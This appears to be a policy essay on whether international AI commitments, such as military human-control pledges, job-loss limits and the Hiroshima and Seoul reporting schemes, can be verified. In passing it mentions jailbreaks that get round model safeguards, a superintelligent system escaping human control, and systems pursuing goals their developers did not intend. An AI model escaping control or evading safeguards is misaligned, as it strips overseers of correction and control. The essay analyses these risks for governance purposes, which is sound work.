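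Anyone with access to a model can test whether it refuses to help with biological weapons, and one detailed answer proves a breach. But such tests can't prove compliance, because users keep finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The essay proposes that developers prove beforehand that their systems will stay within the limits, as operators of nuclear plants must. It concedes that developers of many current language models "probably" cannot. Still, a duty to submit evidence before release is much easier to check than a prohibition on behaviour, since other governments can see whether the evidence exists and repeat the tests. The cryptographic commitments that Harack and colleagues describe could show that a declared data centre was running the model that had passed, but not that a government had no other model.

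### An understanding with no announced checks

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an understanding that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he also said it covered "any military decisions" AI makes, which is much broader. This was an American account, and it mentioned no means of checking compliance.

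Even the narrower version would be very hard to verify. A missile looks the same whether an officer or a program ordered its launch. The order would pass through command centres that neither country will open to the other, and the centres' records would reveal war plans. An inspector who found a person in charge could not rule out a software change later that day. An officer's presence also doesn't guarantee a human decision, since the officer may approve whatever appears on the screen. Harack and colleagues gave rules for AI-enabled weapons their lowest rating for the period after five years of effort.

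When p, the chance of detection, is close to zero, the inequality from earlier in the report leaves one main reason to comply, which is that a government gains nothing by cheating. This is plausible for the decision to start a war. A leader who let software launch a major operation would give up control over the most important decision a government makes, and a software error could bring retaliation. But a ship under attack by dozens of drones may have only seconds to respond, and could be sunk while waiting for an officer to decide. The understanding therefore seems most credible for the decision to launch a major operation and least credible for rapid decisions in battle, where a government might gain a great deal by leaving people out of the decision.

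Fear of the other side could also give a government a reason to cheat. If Chinese commanders believe that American forces will let software start an attack, they may want software ready to respond just as quickly, and the same is true in reverse. A public promise from both leaders could reduce that fear somewhat, although it would prove nothing, because a government planning a surprise attack would make the same promise.

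The promise would probably carry more weight if each leader turned it into orders. Scher similarly suggests that leaders publicly declare secret AI research a serious offence, even when a superior has ordered it. A precedent is the CIA director's 1973 instruction that all employees report activities outside the agency's charter. Scher does not count such statements as verification, but rivals can see them, and they give a commander more reason to worry that someone will object to a forbidden programme. For the Shenzhen understanding, the equivalent would be published military rules stating who must approve an operation. Officials could cite these rules when choosing weapons or training officers. If something went wrong, the two governments would have an agreed standard to discuss, perhaps through the incident channel that Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026)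 describes.

Unverified promises have a mixed record. Harack and colleagues suggest that the great powers accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without verification partly because they did not expect secret violations to seriously threaten their security. The Soviet Union then violated it. The 1991 withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons went better, and the Shenzhen understanding resembles them because a country gives up little by keeping people in charge of major operations and can reverse course. A country would take a much larger risk if it trusted the other side's promise enough to neglect its defences against a surprise attack.

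A hidden violation of the understanding would still be a single event, in which software launched an operation that no person had decided on. A defector or a recovered log could prove it years later, much as Yeltsin's admission settled the argument over Sverdlovsk.

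## Diffuse AI risks and what an inspector could observe

Many of the harms people fear from AI would not involve a single event that investigators could reconstruct, as they could if software launched an attack that no officer had approved. When a thousand companies each decide not to replace a retiring clerk, for example, nobody breaks a promise and inspectors have no site to visit.

### Harm without a culprit

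Writers on AI risk often divide it into misuse, in which someone uses a system to do harm, and accidents, in which a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, added structural risk, which arises when a technology changes the incentives people face. Their example is the European railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables pushed governments towards quick, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilising their armies. Some historians think this helped cause the First World War, even though the railways worked as intended.

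Zwetsloot and Dafoe identify a structural risk by asking what would happen if one person behaved differently. A more careful engineer might prevent an accident, but a structural risk would stay about as high. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah observes, in a comment on the online post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, that calling a problem "structural" suggests no specific person or organisation was at fault.

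*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) focuses more on how harm builds up. A "decisive" risk is a sudden catastrophe, such as a superintelligent system escaping human control. An "accumulative" risk is a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until one more shock causes a collapse. In the paper's scenario for 2040, unemployment, surveillance and faked media have worn down public trust for years when a cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents. Markets crash, and governments can no longer organise a joint response. Kasirzadeh compares this accumulation to that of greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor.

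*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over economies and governments without a collapse or a sudden jump in what AI can do. It argues that these institutions serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI fills these roles better and more cheaply, people lose that source of influence, even if they keep the vote. States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since they depend less on taxing their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

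Diffuse AI risk overlaps with all of these ideas but is narrower. It covers only harm caused by many separate, usually permitted, uses of AI, where stopping any one use would barely reduce the harm. Some structural risks are therefore not diffuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention the fear that AI could help a country find its rival's missile submarines, which would put the rival under pressure to strike first in a crisis. That danger would arise from incentives, but it is not diffuse because a single launch would do the damage. The cyberattack in Kasirzadeh's scenario is also a single crime, although the weakness that makes it so destructive is diffuse.

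City smog is a diffuse risk because no single motorist causes it, even though it is visible, forms quickly and is well understood. A risk can also be hidden, slow or uncertain without being diffuse. An inspector who finds a secret weapons laboratory has found the violation. Training a forbidden model on a small cluster might take most of a year, but it is still one project. Experts may be unsure whether a particular model could help someone make a pathogen, but they can test that model.

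### Five questions for an inspector

Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that international norms on AI would require a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means of monitoring them and credible punishment. Five questions show how far a particular risk allows this:

1. Is there an identifiable act or object? Inspectors need something to find.
2. Is there a threshold? Without one, nobody can say when permitted activity becomes a violation.
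3. Can others attribute the harm to a state? States make these commitments, so the others need to know which one to hold responsible.
4. Can others see the harm coming? A warning gives them time to respond.
5. Does a state gain by secretly breaking the rule? If it does not, inspection has little to deter.

The last question is limited to secret gains because a government may also profit from harm it allows openly. In that case, inspectors would tell the other parties nothing new.

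### The missing office jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the American labour market, and RAISE US reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected. RAISE US is a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, backed by two dozen large companies and philanthropies (Rockefeller Foundation, *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US*, 2026). The estimate compares the actual number of jobs, about 31.9 million, with the about 33.4 million there would be if the trend from 2005 to 2019 had continued (Irwin and Brown, *1m+ missing jobs*, 2026).

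White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023. The other 800,000 or so missing jobs are growth that the trend line predicted but that didn't happen, so the estimate depends heavily on how the researchers drew the line. It runs for almost seven years beyond the period it is based on. If growth would have been a quarter of a percentage point a year slower after 2019 anyway, perhaps because the workforce is ageing, the expected total would be about 32.8 million and the gap about 900,000. If growth would have been half a point slower, the gap would be only about 350,000. The line is based on a period that starts in 2005 and includes the 2008 financial crisis. A line starting in 2010 would probably rise more steeply and produce a larger gap.

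Even a perfect baseline would not show why the jobs were missing. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the reversal of heavy pandemic-era hiring may also have contributed. Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) dates the start of the decline in finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services to late 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but US interest rates had been rising since March of that year, so the timing fits both explanations.

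Comparing jobs that are more and less exposed to AI gives better evidence. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements in American industries that use AI widely was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average. Across the whole economy, that share hardly changed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that among new graduates with the degrees most exposed to AI, employment initially fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent.

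Sweden shows a similar pattern. In *Sweden's White-Collar Workers Now Bear the Brunt of Unemployment*, Farrahi and Enfeldt (2026) report that since November 2022 unemployment has risen by 47 per cent in the quarter of white-collar occupations most exposed to generative AI, and by 10 per cent in moderately exposed ones. They stress that the rise coincided with an economic downturn, and that exposure measures what AI could do in a job, not whether employers have adopted it.

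Other evidence points the other way. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, draws on records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. It found slower wage growth in the occupations that used Claude most, but no detectable effect on employment. *Entry-Level Hiring in the AI Era*, from the Strada Institute for the Future of Work, is based on a spring 2026 survey of nearly 1,500 American executives. Among employers that had at least explored AI, 46 per cent reported more entry-level hiring in 2025 and 13 per cent reported less, according to Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). These figures count employers, not jobs, so cuts at a few large companies could outweigh hiring at many small ones. A US jobs report in autumn 2026 showed 70,000 new jobs in professional and business services,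 in fields thought to be especially exposed to AI, according to the Israeli news report *דוח התעסוקה הפתיע* (Walla, 2026). That is less than a twentieth of the estimated gap.

AI has plausibly reduced openings for some young graduates, but nobody can say how many of the 1.5 million jobs it accounts for. Suppose governments had promised that AI would not reduce their white-collar employment by more than 2 per cent. The American shortfall is about 4.5 per cent of the expected total. Even with the monthly employment figures the United States publishes and access to every payroll in the country, inspectors could not tell whether it had broken its promise, because they could not observe how many jobs there would have been without AI. A limit on the total fall in employment would be easy to check, but a country could breach it because of a recession rather than AI.

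The researchers wrote that the missing workers "aren't being laid off" but were never hired, so there may be no dismissal to investigate. It would also be hard to decide which state was responsible. If a Swedish insurer uses an American model instead of hiring new staff, the Swedish and American governments could each blame the other. Neither government gains much from secretly allowing its own citizens to lose work.

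### Four other risks

Kasirzadeh fears that synthetic documents and recordings will become so hard to tell from genuine ones that people lose their shared ways of checking what is true. An expert can examine one fake video, but much of the damage may come from people no longer believing genuine ones, and nobody knows how many fakes a society can tolerate. A government's covert campaign to mislead foreign voters is easier to fit into arms control because a particular government is responsible for it, intelligence agencies can sometimes trace it, and the government gains by keeping it secret.

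Concentration of power leaves more evidence. Zwetsloot and Dafoe warn that AI may favour big companies so strongly that markets become monopolies without anyone misusing the technology. Inspectors could identify mergers and large contracts, and competition authorities already use market shares as thresholds. Power can also concentrate in a government. Kulveit and colleagues point out that rulers have always depended on soldiers and police officers who might refuse an order. Automated weapons and surveillance would reduce that dependence, and a ruler might well want to hide by how much.

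Declining human influence over institutions is probably the hardest of these risks to observe. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, AI's share of national income and the complexity of new laws. But they leave open where the tipping points are and how to tell useful assistance from a loss of control. If an official approves 98 out of every 100 AI recommendations, the office's records would look the same whether the official was carefully checking good advice or had stopped reading it.

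The decline is also uncertain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If social disruption cut investment in AI, the process might slow. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that cumulative effects are too complex to track, and replies that this complexity is a reason to develop better monitoring. Such monitoring could warn governments to act, but it would not necessarily show that anyone had broken a rule.

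Pressure to cut safety work is easier to trace to particular decisions. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Zwetsloot and Dafoe explain that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking system to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the system off. The engineers worried that overly sensitive braking would make the car look bad beside competitors' vehicles, and that a new chief executive might close their unit. An inspector could have found that the system was off before the crash, but replacing the engineers would have left their successors under the same pressure.

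| Risk | Identifiable act or object? | Threshold? | Attributable to a state? | Visible beforehand? | Gain from a secret breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Rarely; often a job nobody advertises | Only an arbitrary one | Rarely | Partly, in job advertisements | Little |
| Damage to public knowledge | Individual fakes, but not the loss of trust | None known | Only for state campaigns | Rarely | Yes, for campaigns abroad |
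| Concentration of power | Often: mergers, contracts, surveillance systems | Market shares, for companies | Sometimes | Partly | Yes, for some rulers |
| Declining human influence | Rarely | None known | Mostly, for a state's own institutions | Partly, from trends | Little, except for some rulers |
| Pressure to cut safety work | Skipped tests and disabled safeguards | Yes, if rules set minimum tests | Often, through the developer's home state | Yes, before release | Yes, if safety work causes delay |

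Inspectors could therefore use much of the arms controllers' method to verify an agreement on minimum safety tests, although they would detect a skipped test more easily than the pressure to skip it. The method would be of little use for verifying a promise to preserve jobs or human influence, even if inspectors had unlimited access.

### Self-inflicted harm and free-riding

People who lose office jobs to AI usually live under the government that allowed it. In this respect, job loss resembles a human rights violation, because the government harms its own people and other countries have little reason to intervene. But a country that restricts AI to protect jobs may lose sales to one that does not, so each has a reason to free-ride on the other's restrictions, as with climate policy.

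A made-up example shows how the same risk can be of either kind. Suppose restricting AI saves a country jobs worth 5 and costs it 3 in lost efficiency. If only one of two countries restricts AI, it also loses export business worth either 4 or 1 to the other.

| One country's choice | Its result if exports worth 4 are at stake | Its result if exports worth 1 are at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrict | 2 | 2 |
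| It restricts alone | −2 | 1 |
| Only the other restricts | 4 | 1 |
| Neither restricts | 0 | 0 |

When exports worth 4 are at stake, each country does better by leaving AI unrestricted whatever the other does, so both end up with 0 instead of 2. When only 1 is at stake, each does better by restricting AI, even if the other does not. Jobs in software exports may be closer to the first case, and jobs in local government to the second. Inspectors would add little in either case, because a country can usually see whether its competitor has passed a law restricting AI. As with climate, the difficulty is responding to a country that is visibly free-riding.

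Damage to public knowledge also falls both at home and abroad. A country that lets fakes flood its own media harms itself, but fakes cross borders, and governments may tolerate companies that profit from spreading them abroad. A government that uses AI to concentrate power mainly harms its own citizens, while a country that protects a dominant company may gain at other countries' expense.

Developers are tempted to cut safety work mostly so they can free-ride on others' caution. Everyone gains from caution, but a developer that skips a test may release its model first. Fear of falling behind can have the same effect. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, as saying that the United States would probably adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage in speed. In such cases, checks that only reassured each side about the other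 might help.

Commitments to preserve human influence could be modelled on human rights treaties, since losing that influence looks like a harm a country does to itself. In Simmons's account, those treaties work mainly through voters, courts and campaigners at home. If AI makes a government less dependent on its citizens, it weakens the people who would have to enforce the commitment. Reporting might therefore work best early, while officials still have to answer to the public.

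### Limiting AI at the source

Arms controllers can reply that inspectors do not need to observe these harms. If governments limited the computing power or capability of new models, which they may be able to check, job loss and the other diffuse harms should shrink too. Similarly, the parties to the Montreal Protocol restricted the production of ozone-depleting chemicals instead of trying to monitor every refrigerator and spray can that contained them. Advanced chips also come from very few factories. Limiting AI at its source could reduce several harms at once, without anyone having to prove which jobs were lost to AI or which government was to blame.

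This argument is strongest when applied to declining human influence. Kulveit and colleagues expect that decline to come mainly from AI that outcompetes people at almost everything, from office work to companionship. If governments stopped development before AI reached that point, employers and states would still need people. A slower pace would also give societies time to develop cultural "antibodies", their term for the habits of caution that people learn after living with a new technology. A cap that each side could verify might also ease the pressure to cut safety work, because developers could no longer get ahead by training a larger model.

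But computing power has a much looser connection to harm than CFCs or coal do. A model's effect on jobs depends on what it can do and how widely employers use it. Suppose today's models could do 20 per cent of the tasks in an office, and employers have so far handed over a quarter of those tasks:

| | Tasks AI can do | Share of those handed over | Office work AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 20% | 25% | 5% |
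| Later, with capability frozen now | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| Later, with no limit | 60% | 100% | 60% |

In this example the freeze prevents almost three-quarters of the further change, which is a large benefit. But the amount of office work that AI does still quadruples after the freeze takes effect, even though no one breaks the agreement. Perfect inspection results would be of little help to the workers affected by this increase.

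Any part AI played in the missing American jobs and the rise in Swedish unemployment came from models already in use. A cap on training cannot recall the copies of downloadable models that many companies and individuals have. Those models can already produce convincing fakes, so the cap would do little about damage to public knowledge. It could even worsen the concentration of power if only a few licensed developers were allowed to train models near the limit.

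Governments could also limit the computation used to run models, which would affect many existing systems. This would restrict medical and scientific uses along with harmful ones unless officials decided which uses to allow, and to do that they would need to know what each system was doing. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the incentive to get around a restriction on AI grows with the value it sacrifices, and that countries that forgo AI's benefits on their own may fall behind countries whose people have less influence. They expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, though these could buy time for better solutions.

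Kasirzadeh would combine central control of advanced AI development, similar to nuclear non-proliferation, with a network of bodies that watch for accumulating harm in particular sectors. Financial regulators already look for risks that could spread from one bank to another in a similar way. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, repeats Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risks, but its examples of verification cover training runs, safety tests and evaluations of what models can do. Those checks suit limits on AI development, which help most against harms that depend on models nobody has built yet. To address harms from software that employers have already installed, governments would have to look at how people use it.

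## Reporting and peer review applied to AI

Governments have few reports on how people use AI. Under most existing schemes, companies are asked to report how they manage risks. A company's promise is not a commitment between states, so no government has broken a commitment if the company fails to report.

| Scheme | Who reports | On what | Who reviews | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima framework | Organisations that volunteer | How they manage AI risks | The OECD, which analyses the reports together | Publication |
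| Seoul promises of 2024 | AI developers | Plans for severe risks | Outside groups, unofficially | Publicity |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Governments that join | Steps to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | A conference of those governments | Discussion and recommendations |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Scientists | Research on AI's benefits, risks and effects | Governments discuss the findings | Nothing binding |
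| US–China incident channel | The two governments | AI incidents | Each other | Unclear |

### The Hiroshima questionnaire

In 2023, during Japan's presidency, the G7 countries issued a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Its 11 actions include assessing risks, reporting incidents and helping people recognise AI-generated material. At the G7's request, the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, then wrote a questionnaire based on the code. The questionnaire asks about an organisation's practices and policies, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD publishes the answers, and it analyses those it receives by a set date.

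The scheme opened in February 2025 and grew slowly. The OECD published reports from 19 companies that April, according to *Reporting Framework*, a page from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline from the Washington policy group CAIDP, puts the total at 25 by May 2026. But *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025) notes that the early reporters included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so the scheme reached several of the most important developers.

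The companies' reports are hard to compare. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists a 10-page report from ABEJA, a Japanese technology company, and a 23-page one from Amazon. This Brookings study, which draws on the reports, surveys and interviews, found that companies benefited internally from writing the reports but that there was uncertainty about whom they were for. It recommended stronger checks on the information in them. A summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP, at a Mexican university, describes most first-round reports as general accounts with few figures. A company can answer the question by saying that it tests its models for bias, but outsiders can't compare that answer with others as they could a failure rate on a named test.

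Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed 20 of the reports for the OECD. Their study looks for patterns across organisations. No panel questions a company about its answers as a treaty body questions a government. The OECD stresses that listing a company is neither an endorsement nor a certification, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. The scheme therefore consists of self-reporting by companies instead of states, with very little peer review.

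A second version, launched in May 2026, may be more useful for diffuse risks because it has separate questions for organisations that use AI systems built by others. OECD (2026) lists more than 50 organisations that promised to report, including OpenAI, Microsoft, the Paris transport operator RATP and the online clothes shop Zalando. The list doesn't include any of the large Chinese developers, or Google and Anthropic, which reported in the first round and could still do so in this one. A retailer's report could show how it supervises AI, but it would be more useful for studying job loss if it also gave the number of customer-service workers before and after the retailer started using AI.

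### The promises made in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made promises to the British and South Korean governments about their most advanced AI models. Each would define the level of severe risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model it could not keep below that level. They also agreed to publish their plans, usually called safety frameworks, before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more companies signed later, bringing the total to 20.

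When the deadline passed, an American watchdog group called the Midas Project published a tracker of the first 16 signatories. According to ITU, the group found that six had fully met the promise, four had partly met it and six had fallen short. The group graded the text of each policy and, where there was evidence, the company's actions. The Midas Project (2025) gave its highest grade, a B-minus, to Anthropic and gave six companies an F. It also considered every company's risk thresholds vague, so a company could meet the promise with a rather weak plan.

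The grades are one group's opinion, but anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that tests AI models, later included 12 frameworks from the 20 signatories. Six companies had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) likewise reported that eight of the 20 had failed to publish a framework, including all three Chinese signatories.

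The Midas Project checked for every part of the promise, while METR lists any safety framework a signatory has published, so the rise from six to 12 does not mean that compliance doubled. Meta and xAI are on METR's list even though the Midas Project had found their policies incomplete.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria covering how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. The scores were low, and many promises were too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them. Some promises were also conditional. In early 2025 Meta promised certain protections against model theft only as far as they were "commercially practicable". Google wrote that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, a condition that resembles the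 arms controllers' worry about unverified limits.

Even if a company's framework is precise, outsiders may not know whether the company follows it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for outside reviewers and notes that Anthropic and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, had promised to commission such reviews. A reviewer whom the company chooses and pays is less independent than an inspector, but can see internal records that a watchdog group cannot.

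Nobody is officially responsible for following up on the Seoul promises. Each summit's host government provides the staff, and the host changes from one summit to the next. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends a permanent secretariat that would keep asking companies what they had done. It would first check whether promised documents exist, since that is easiest, and later whether outside assessors had been able to test new models.

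Results from an earlier set of promises were just as uneven. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the US government from July 2023 onwards. The six that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten averaged 41 per cent. The Forum publishes guidance that may have helped its members. But they were also among the largest AI developers, with more staff and closer public scrutiny, so they might have scored well without it. The same selection problem affects studies of whether human rights treaties work.

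### What governments report to one another

The Council of Europe's AI convention, a treaty between states, opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the European Union signed that day. A signature alone does not oblige anyone to report. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, to enter into force.

A government that joins must report within two years on how it has carried out the treaty, and periodically after that. Its report covers AI used by public authorities, or by companies acting for them, and how the government handles risks from other companies' AI. The government can apply the treaty's principles to those other companies directly or choose different measures. A Conference of the Parties, made up of the member governments, decides what form the reports take. It can discuss problems and make recommendations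 but cannot send inspectors or impose penalties. Each government must also have an independent domestic body to oversee compliance.

Some of the treaty's duties concern diffuse risks. Governments must protect democratic processes and people's ability to form opinions freely, and AI can damage both even when no single fake is decisive. But the treaty does not cover national defence or most research on systems not yet in use, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security. A ruler who wanted to hide how far automated surveillance had replaced police officers could try to claim the security exemption.

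In August 2025, the UN General Assembly decided to create a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue at which governments discuss AI policy. It scheduled the Dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Each year, the panel is to summarise existing research on AI's benefits, risks and effects, without recommending particular policies, and present the summary to the Dialogue. Its mandate excludes military AI. Governments do not report to the panel, and it cannot demand companies' records. It could still compare evidence from several countries, for example on graduate hiring, which would be more informative than one country's figures.

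China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, after a summit in Washington. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. The Chinese statement was one page long and gave few details, so it is unclear what counts as an incident, whether a government must report one, or how soon.

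In a crisis, such a channel might prevent retaliation for an accident. If an AI agent running in one country broke into a hospital network in the other, the first country could quickly explain what had happened, and the second could check the explanation against its own computer logs. The channel would help less with diffuse harm, which seldom produces an incident to report.

Britain has proposed a broader agreement, the Manchester Compact, which it wants the G20 countries to adopt during its presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

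1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good.

The second and third aims could become duties that other governments can check, such as a deadline for incident reports or a right for experts to test a model. The fourth comes closest to covering diffuse harm but is the hardest to turn into a duty. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The proposal does not yet specify whether governments would report on their developers or what would happen to a country that broke its commitments.

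### Are the conditions for useful reporting in place?

The human rights, climate and ozone agreements suggest four conditions under which reporting is more likely to influence conduct. Outsiders have independent data with which to test the reports, groups at home can use them, reviewers return regularly, and a bad result has consequences. For diffuse AI risks, the existing schemes meet these conditions only in part:

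| Scheme | Independent data | Groups at home able to use it | Repeated review | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima framework | Little | Partly: the reports are public | Partly: annual updates are voluntary | None beyond publicity |
| Seoul promises | Partly: on published plans, less on conduct | Partly | No official review | None beyond publicity |
| Council of Europe convention | Partly, outside the exemptions | Yes, in countries with free media and courts | Yes, for governments that join | Only through institutions at home |
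| UN panel and Dialogue | Yes, where research exists | Partly | Of the evidence, but not of each state | None |
| US–China channel | Mostly secret | No | Possibly, through further talks | None announced |

Most of the useful independent data on diffuse harm come from outside these schemes. Statistical offices publish employment figures whether or not a company answers the OECD's questionnaire. But those figures do not show which employers use AI or for what. Employers know this but seldom publish it in a form that others can compare, which is partly why the missing office jobs in the United States are hard to explain. A report that combined data on an employer's AI use and its hiring would help more than a longer account of its risk policies.

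Trade unions, journalists and consumer groups could make use of better reports. Reports under the Council of Europe convention would help them most, because they could hold their own government to a legal commitment, as campaigners have done with human rights treaties. They can use the Hiroshima reports to embarrass a company, but not to accuse a state of breaking a commitment, because the state has not made one.

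Repeated review is the easiest condition to fix because the OECD and the UN already have staff and a timetable. Consequences are largely missing. The Paris Agreement's compliance committee at least writes to governments that fail to submit a document, while the Seoul signatories that published nothing faced little more than a bad grade from a watchdog group.

### Does reporting become an excuse?

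A weak reporting scheme could do harm if governments point to it instead of passing a stronger rule. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, favour a broad AI treaty but warn that vague duties may create an "illusion of comprehensive international regulation" and distract from better solutions. Some governments may treat the minimum as all they have to do, or join the general treaty and refuse the detailed agreements meant to follow.

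Those later agreements can take a long time. The general treaty is usually called a framework convention, and the detailed agreements that follow are its protocols. Villalobos and Maas give the intervals between the dates when each took effect:

| Framework convention | Later agreement | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| UN climate convention | Kyoto Protocol | 11 years |
| UN climate convention | Paris Agreement | 22 years |
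| Convention on Biological Diversity | Cartagena Protocol, on modified organisms | 10 years |
| Convention on Biological Diversity | Nagoya Protocol, on sharing benefits from genetic resources | 21 years |
| Vienna Convention, on the ozone layer | Montreal Protocol | 4 months |

At the pace of the first four, an AI convention that took effect in 2028 would have no detailed rules in force until at least 2038.

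The Midas Project warned that companies could benefit from the reputation a safety promise brings without keeping it, much as Hathaway argued about governments that ratify human rights treaties. It is difficult to prove that such promises displaced stronger rules, because nobody knows which rules governments would otherwise have adopted.

Defenders of reporting reply that governments cannot write good rules until they have agreed what to measure. The ozone agreements support this view. The Vienna Convention of 1985 mainly provided for research and information exchange and set no limits on CFCs, yet governments agreed to limits in the Montreal Protocol less than three years later. The convention was probably not the only reason they moved so quickly, since scientists also reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985. Villalobos and Maas add that a specific treaty written in haste could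 lock in poor rules for decades, because treaties with many parties are so hard to amend.

Shared definitions could be especially useful for detecting diffuse harm. Suppose 1,000 employers, each with 100 office workers, report every year how much they use AI and how many vacant posts they leave unfilled. Half use AI heavily and leave an average of three posts unfilled; the other half leave one. A single report would be weak evidence, because an employer might leave three posts unfilled after a year of poor sales. But together, the 500 heavy users have 1,000 fewer office workers than if they had left an average of one post unfilled. This would not prove that AI was the cause, since companies already cutting costs might adopt it sooner. The evidence would be stronger if employers began leaving more posts unfilled after they adopted AI.

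For that comparison to work, all 1,000 employers must mean the same thing by "heavy use" and "unfilled". The first Hiroshima reports did little to build such shared definitions. According to the OECD, participants wanted more structured guidance. The second version of the questionnaire links to the OECD's catalogue of tools and metrics. The next analysis should show whether companies give more figures.

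Some evidence suggests that voluntary reporting and law can support each other. According to Stelling and colleagues, new legislation increasingly builds companies' voluntary safety frameworks into its reporting requirements, though the law may inherit the frameworks' vagueness. Law also influences voluntary reporting. Hersey found that companies' Hiroshima reports emphasised EU legislation as a source of their approach. These examples make displacement look less likely where strong rules already exist, but they are less reassuring about countries that have only the voluntary scheme. In those countries, reporting is less likely to become an excuse if governments set a date by which they must negotiate something stronger.

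### Proposals that mix inspection and reporting

Villalobos and Maas would include such dates in a framework convention on AI. The convention would list protocols that governments had to negotiate, perhaps within fixed periods. A single convention might also prevent the United States and its allies from writing one set of rules while a rival group led by China wrote another.

Where governments already agree and the technical questions are reasonably clear, the proposed convention would set specific duties from the start, and an international institution could check compliance at once. The proposal's examples are prohibitions on highly advanced AI systems that can plan far ahead, that may pursue goals their developers did not intend, or that people could easily misuse. On subjects such as fake videos, unequal treatment of different groups and the sharing of AI's benefits, governments would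 begin with general duties and mostly report on their progress. If full verification proved politically impossible, the convention would start with a basic system that its member governments could strengthen without a new protocol. It could also make access to markets or shared AI technology depend on compliance.

The list of prohibitions is probably the weakest part of Villalobos and Maas's plan. Governments may agree that dangerous systems should not exist without agreeing how to recognise them. Tests of whether a model can plan far ahead or will help with biological weapons could prove a breach but not compliance. Villalobos and Maas cite UN resolutions in favour of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI as a sign of common ground, but a government can vote for those resolutions and still reject a ban that applies to its own companies. The plan also relies mostly on general duties to address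 diffuse harms, and the risk of an empty agreement is greatest for those duties.

In Pearls and Irritations' *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, former Spanish foreign minister Ana Palacio proposes a system modelled on the Paris Agreement, with added checks. Technical and political bodies would regularly review evolving commitments. Independent testers would examine systems that could endanger computer security, biological safety or critical infrastructure, or that take part in military decisions. Companies would have to report incidents. The agreement would also include shared standards for testing models and rules for using AI in sensitive sectors, which the same bodies would review and tighten over time.

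Independent testing is least promising for military decisions, because the tests would reveal how a country plans to fight. Palacio wants political bodies that can impose consequences on those who ignore their commitments, but does not say what the consequences would be or why a powerful country would accept them. Nearly every government joined the Paris Agreement partly because it had no such penalties.

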